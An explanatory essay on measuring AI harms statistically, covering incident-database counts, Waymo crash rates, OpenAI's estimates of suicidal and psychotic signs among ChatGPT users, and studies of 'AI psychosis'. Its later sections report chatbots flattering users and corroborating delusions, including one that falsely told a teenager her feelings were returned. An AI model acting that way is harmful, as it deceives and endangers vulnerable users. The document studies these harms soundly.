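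News outlets can also report a database's own commentary as a research finding. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post in which the AI Incident Database said that fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) was "now a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

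### Miles driven and GitHub stars

Abraham and colleagues tried to estimate the risk by adding denominators. Self-driving cars suited this method best because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

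The news count and the collision count had a correlation of only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that analysts can learn almost nothing about the collision count from the news count.

A low correlation was likely anyway, because the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, and counts that small vary mostly by chance. If California had ten collisions in an average month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered a random 6% of them, the correlation would be only about 0.37. The measured correlation is lower, but the database also includes crashes in other states and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which the California reports leave out.

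From December 2020 to November 2024, the period for which mileage figures were available, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the number per million miles fell. This suggests that an increase in driving kept the count up. But the drop in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change in risk.

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so in place of that count the researchers used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every two years, and also adjusted for Google searches for "deepfake". The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted number jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

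The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues changed the rate at which stars lose weight over time, so the result does not depend on one setting. This does not show that stars measure use. A curious programmer who stars the software but never runs it adds as much to the denominator as a criminal who makes a thousand fake videos with it, and people who use a commercial app add nothing. The researchers accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per deepfake.

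They conclude that no one can calculate the exact risk from current reporting, and propose that experts instead place each type of harm in a phase, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". In their demonstration with self-driving cars, they assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. This helped them identify when companies started and stopped operating in California. But it could not reveal whether a car had become more dangerous, because they had assumed from the start that this seldom happens.

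### Waymo and the human benchmark

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes both its crashes and its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% less than the human benchmark of 3.77. At those rates, its cars had about 182 such crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's figures also imply 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Because a count of three is so small, the true reduction in these crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

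The human benchmark is harder to measure than Waymo's rate. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage or injury, but human drivers often don't tell the police about a crash. Waymo raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the difference. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive, because busy central streets have more crashes than quiet suburbs.

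In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, published an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, which reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. The overall results agree fairly well with Waymo's, but the results for individual cities do not.

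| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| All cities studied | 82% lower | 68% lower |

Austin had few crashes in the IIHS data, so chance could explain its result. The benchmark probably explains part of San Francisco's result. Waymo's injury rate varied only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles among its five cities, while its human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the small advantage IIHS found in San Francisco may reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable.

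How crashes are classified has a large effect on the numerator. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the IIHS researchers started with 736 reports of autonomous vehicle crashes and had to decide which were serious enough to compare with the human-driver crashes in police files. If they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they counted, the true reduction would be 37% instead of 68%. Injury crashes take less judgment to classify, and for those IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

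Critics also disagree about what the benchmark should be. Streetsblog USA considers the human standard "way too low". The human average includes drunk drivers, so beating it does not show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver or a bus. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' association, wants data on the frequency, cause and cost of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Some claims data exist, including a 2024 comparison of liability claims, cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), that also found substantial reductions.

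Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. At the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, about three people would die in 271 million miles of human driving. If Waymo were exactly as dangerous, it would still have a 4% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system could not keep track of a much larger driverless fleet, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026).

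### "Extremely rare" and over a million people

Chatbot companies know how many people use their products, but harm to a user's mental health is much harder to identify than a crash. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of mania or psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions or hallucinations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

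OpenAI called ChatGPT conversations about suicide "extremely rare", which describes the rate, about one user in 670. A headline could also accurately report the total, over a million people a week. A company that wants to look safe has an obvious reason to prefer the rate, as a critic does to prefer the total.

The rate also depends on whether it is measured per user or per message. Signs of possible psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages, because even a very ill person sends many ordinary messages. The period matters even more. If the same 1.2 million people had suicidal conversations every week, 0.15% of users would be affected over a year, but if they were different people each week, 7.8% would be.

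Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT caused the distress. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and some may feel better afterwards.

The totals are also sensitive to false positives, which OpenAI compares to healthy people who test positive for a rare disease. If its system wrongly flagged just one healthy user in 1,430, it would produce all 560,000 apparent cases of psychosis or mania without a single real one. But the system also misses real cases, which makes the total too low. The two errors combine as follows:

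true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

where sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags. OpenAI did not publish these error rates with its estimates, so the ones in this table are invented.

| Real cases flagged | Other users wrongly flagged | True share of users | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
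| 80% | 0.01% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.12% | 960,000 |

All three systems would flag 0.07% of users. OpenAI itself warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

Mengesha and colleagues used the 0.15% estimate to examine whether chatbots are becoming safer. They calculate that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations (60%) in 2024 and 4 million (33%) in 2025. On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation even though the total number of bad responses grew.

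The totals are probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues took the shares of bad responses from OpenAI's tests, but OpenAI picks difficult conversations for those tests and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The researchers also applied the 0.15% figure from October 2025 to both years, so the tripling of conversations comes entirely from their estimate of user growth. The improvement may still be real, because OpenAI's newer models did better on the same kinds of test. Allowing for uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell.

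### Masley's billion users

In spring 2025, journalists began to report on people who had come to believe that a chatbot was God or had chosen them for a mission. Masley (2025), in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, replied that such stories are unsurprising when a billion people use chatbots every week. He estimated from the number of people with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder that one person in 444 is highly prone to religious delusions, which implies 2.25 million of the weekly users. He then assumed that 10,000 users, or one in 100,000, believe a chatbot is God.

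Masley is right that the stories alone do not show that chatbots are unusually dangerous. As in the argument about Chinese robbers, journalists would find tragic stories among a billion users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's sanity. He makes a useful comparison with YouTube, where some of the billion weekly users presumably believe that God speaks to them through recommended videos.

But his numbers cannot show that chatbots are harmless. The 10,000 comes from a headline about "tens of thousands" of believers, and Masley himself says that nobody has good figures. More importantly, he compares 2.25 million users who might have a religious delusion at some point because of a long-term illness with 10,000 people who recently developed a particular delusion. Even if chatbots had caused all 10,000 cases, the number of vulnerable users would still be 2.25 million, and the comparison would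 look the same.

A better baseline would be the number of users who would have developed a new delusion over the same months without a chatbot. If 200,000 of a billion people normally become psychotic for the first time each year, and chatbots raised that number by 5%, they would cause 10,000 extra cases a year. Each case would look unsurprising because ordinary cases are 20 times as common, but 10,000 extra cases of a serious illness would still be a great deal of harm.

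Masley thinks that people who spiral into delusions while using a chatbot would otherwise have found similar material through Google. That may be true of some of them, but others might have had a milder or shorter episode, or talked to a friend who disagreed with them. His argument needs evidence about what would have happened without the chatbot, which the number of users does not provide.

Masley also responds to a claim that the movement reached "critical mass" in April and May 2025, saying that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled at around that time. Mengesha and colleagues give 300 million weekly users in January 2025, and Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, give 700 million in July. At a steady pace, the number of users would have doubled every five months and grown by about a third over April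 and May. Growth may have been faster that spring, so Masley's explanation could account for a good part of any growth in the movement, but these figures do not confirm that users doubled within those two months.

A rival explanation is that ChatGPT changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model behind ChatGPT, and users found it too flattering. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and withdrew the update within days, which limits how many of May's reports the update alone could explain. If user growth was the cause, the number of cases per user should have stayed constant. If the update was the cause, cases per user should have jumped in late April for ChatGPT but not for other chatbots. Testing this would take monthly counts of new cases for each chatbot, which neither Masley nor the articles he criticises had.

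### Alexander's survey

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to measure how common "AI psychosis" is. The term refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but it is not a formal diagnosis. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes his survey of 4,156 readers, who did not know the topic before they started. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of it.

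The readers reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that each reader had about 150 close contacts, or 623,400 in all, which gives one case per 8,100 people. He rounded this to a yearly incidence (new cases per year) of 1 in 10,000. Of the 60 cases that seemed relevant and that he could classify, 19 people had already had a psychotic illness, 19 had other risk factors, and 16 had merely adopted odd ideas. The other 6 had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor, so his strict estimate is 1 in 100,000.

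To test the method, Alexander also asked readers how many people close to them were identical twins or were named Michael. The answers implied rates of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the true rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. This is good evidence that 150 is a reasonable denominator for things people know about their friends. But people are far less likely to know about a friend's delusions than a friend's name. If readers would have heard about only a third of the cases, the true rate is three times the estimate.

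The estimate could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Alexander assumes all the cases occurred within about a year. If they were spread over two years, the yearly rate would be half as high. His denominator includes people who never use chatbots, so the rate among users must be higher. The strict estimate is based on six people, so allowing for chance alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 280,000. That estimate also depends on readers knowing their friends' psychiatric histories.

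Astral Codex Ten gives the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and for that purpose it is far better than a number from a headline. For a billion users, it would mean 100,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 10,000 by the strict one. The strict total happens to equal Masley's assumed figure, but the two count different things. Even the strict count has no baseline, and it needs one because some people with no known risk factor become psychotic every year without a chatbot.

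### What clinical records add

Medical records cover a known number of patients and include doctors' diagnoses. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had, in their judgment, made the psychosis worse. That is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700.

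Bergson and colleagues say this figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity is a coincidence, because their denominator is psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are all users in one week and all messages. They divided by everyone who received mental health care, although they describe their estimate as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. If 5% of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the share among that 5% would be 0.26%.

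A Danish study, *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, searched the psychiatric records of one region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem, with 11 cases among almost 54,000 patients, or 0.02%. The study also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

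Both studies can find only what a doctor or nurse asked about and wrote down. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the Danish researchers, says he thinks part of the rise in such notes reflects greater awareness among staff, and that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". Neither study shows how many of these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot.

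At Vanderbilt, 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of the illness may be especially vulnerable. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to hear about the chatbot. The researchers judged that chatbots had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had worsened existing symptoms in 18.

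They also note that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but say that their design cannot establish a cause. Growth in use alone could explain this share. About 88% of all ChatGPT use during the study period also came after that release, based on Mengesha and colleagues' figures for weekly users and assuming steady growth between those figures and no growth after December 2025.

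Similar reasoning applies to comparisons between chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who answered a survey about harm to themselves or someone they knew. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the accounts, but it also had roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots in 2024 and 2025, so the 68% does not by itself show that ChatGPT is riskier than the others. The accounts do provide useful detail. For example, 46% of the 102 that involved delusions included a belief that the AI was conscious. The survey cannot show how common such beliefs are among chatbot users, because people with no harm to report had little reason to respond.

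Comparing heavy users with other people would provide a denominator but might still mislead. In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed American adults aged 18 to 25 and measured symptoms that can precede psychosis. People with high scores were no more likely to have tried a chatbot than people with low scores, but among those who had tried one, 22% of high scorers used it several times a day, compared with 10% of low scorers. Of the very frequent users, 47% had high scores, compared with 26% of the rest. Chatbots may have worsened the symptoms, or people with symptoms may have sought out chatbots for support. As with the survey of mushroom eaters, telling these explanations apart would take a study that measures symptoms first and then follows people over time.

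### What chat logs can show

Several families have sued chatbot companies after a relative's suicide, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards. Conversation records in such cases can provide evidence that a rate cannot. They show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, how the chatbot responded to signs of danger, and whether the user's belief grew over weeks of the chatbot agreeing or was already fully formed in the first message.

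*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. They had found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers to questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. These replies came before the hospital visit and matched her delusions of grandeur. But she also had a slight fever and had not slept for a week, so the chat log does not establish that the chatbot was the main cause.

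*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes another case, in which doctors concluded that the chatbot had supported the patient's delusions but was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. A log of a chatbot agreeing with a false belief cannot show what the person would have believed if the chatbot had disagreed.

Researchers can test part of that question by giving the same conversation to different chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of those conversations. Every model receives the same messages, so differences between their replies must come from the models, even if vulnerable people prefer certain chatbots. But the recorded users cannot react to the new replies, so the test cannot show how many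 people the chatbots harm.

Logs from lawsuits are also a highly selected sample, because families sue over the worst conversations they find. A company or an independent auditor would have to read a random sample of conversations with people in distress to learn how often a chatbot responds dangerously. A court does not need that rate to decide whether one chatbot's replies to one teenager were negligent, just as the French judges did not need France Télécom's suicide rate.
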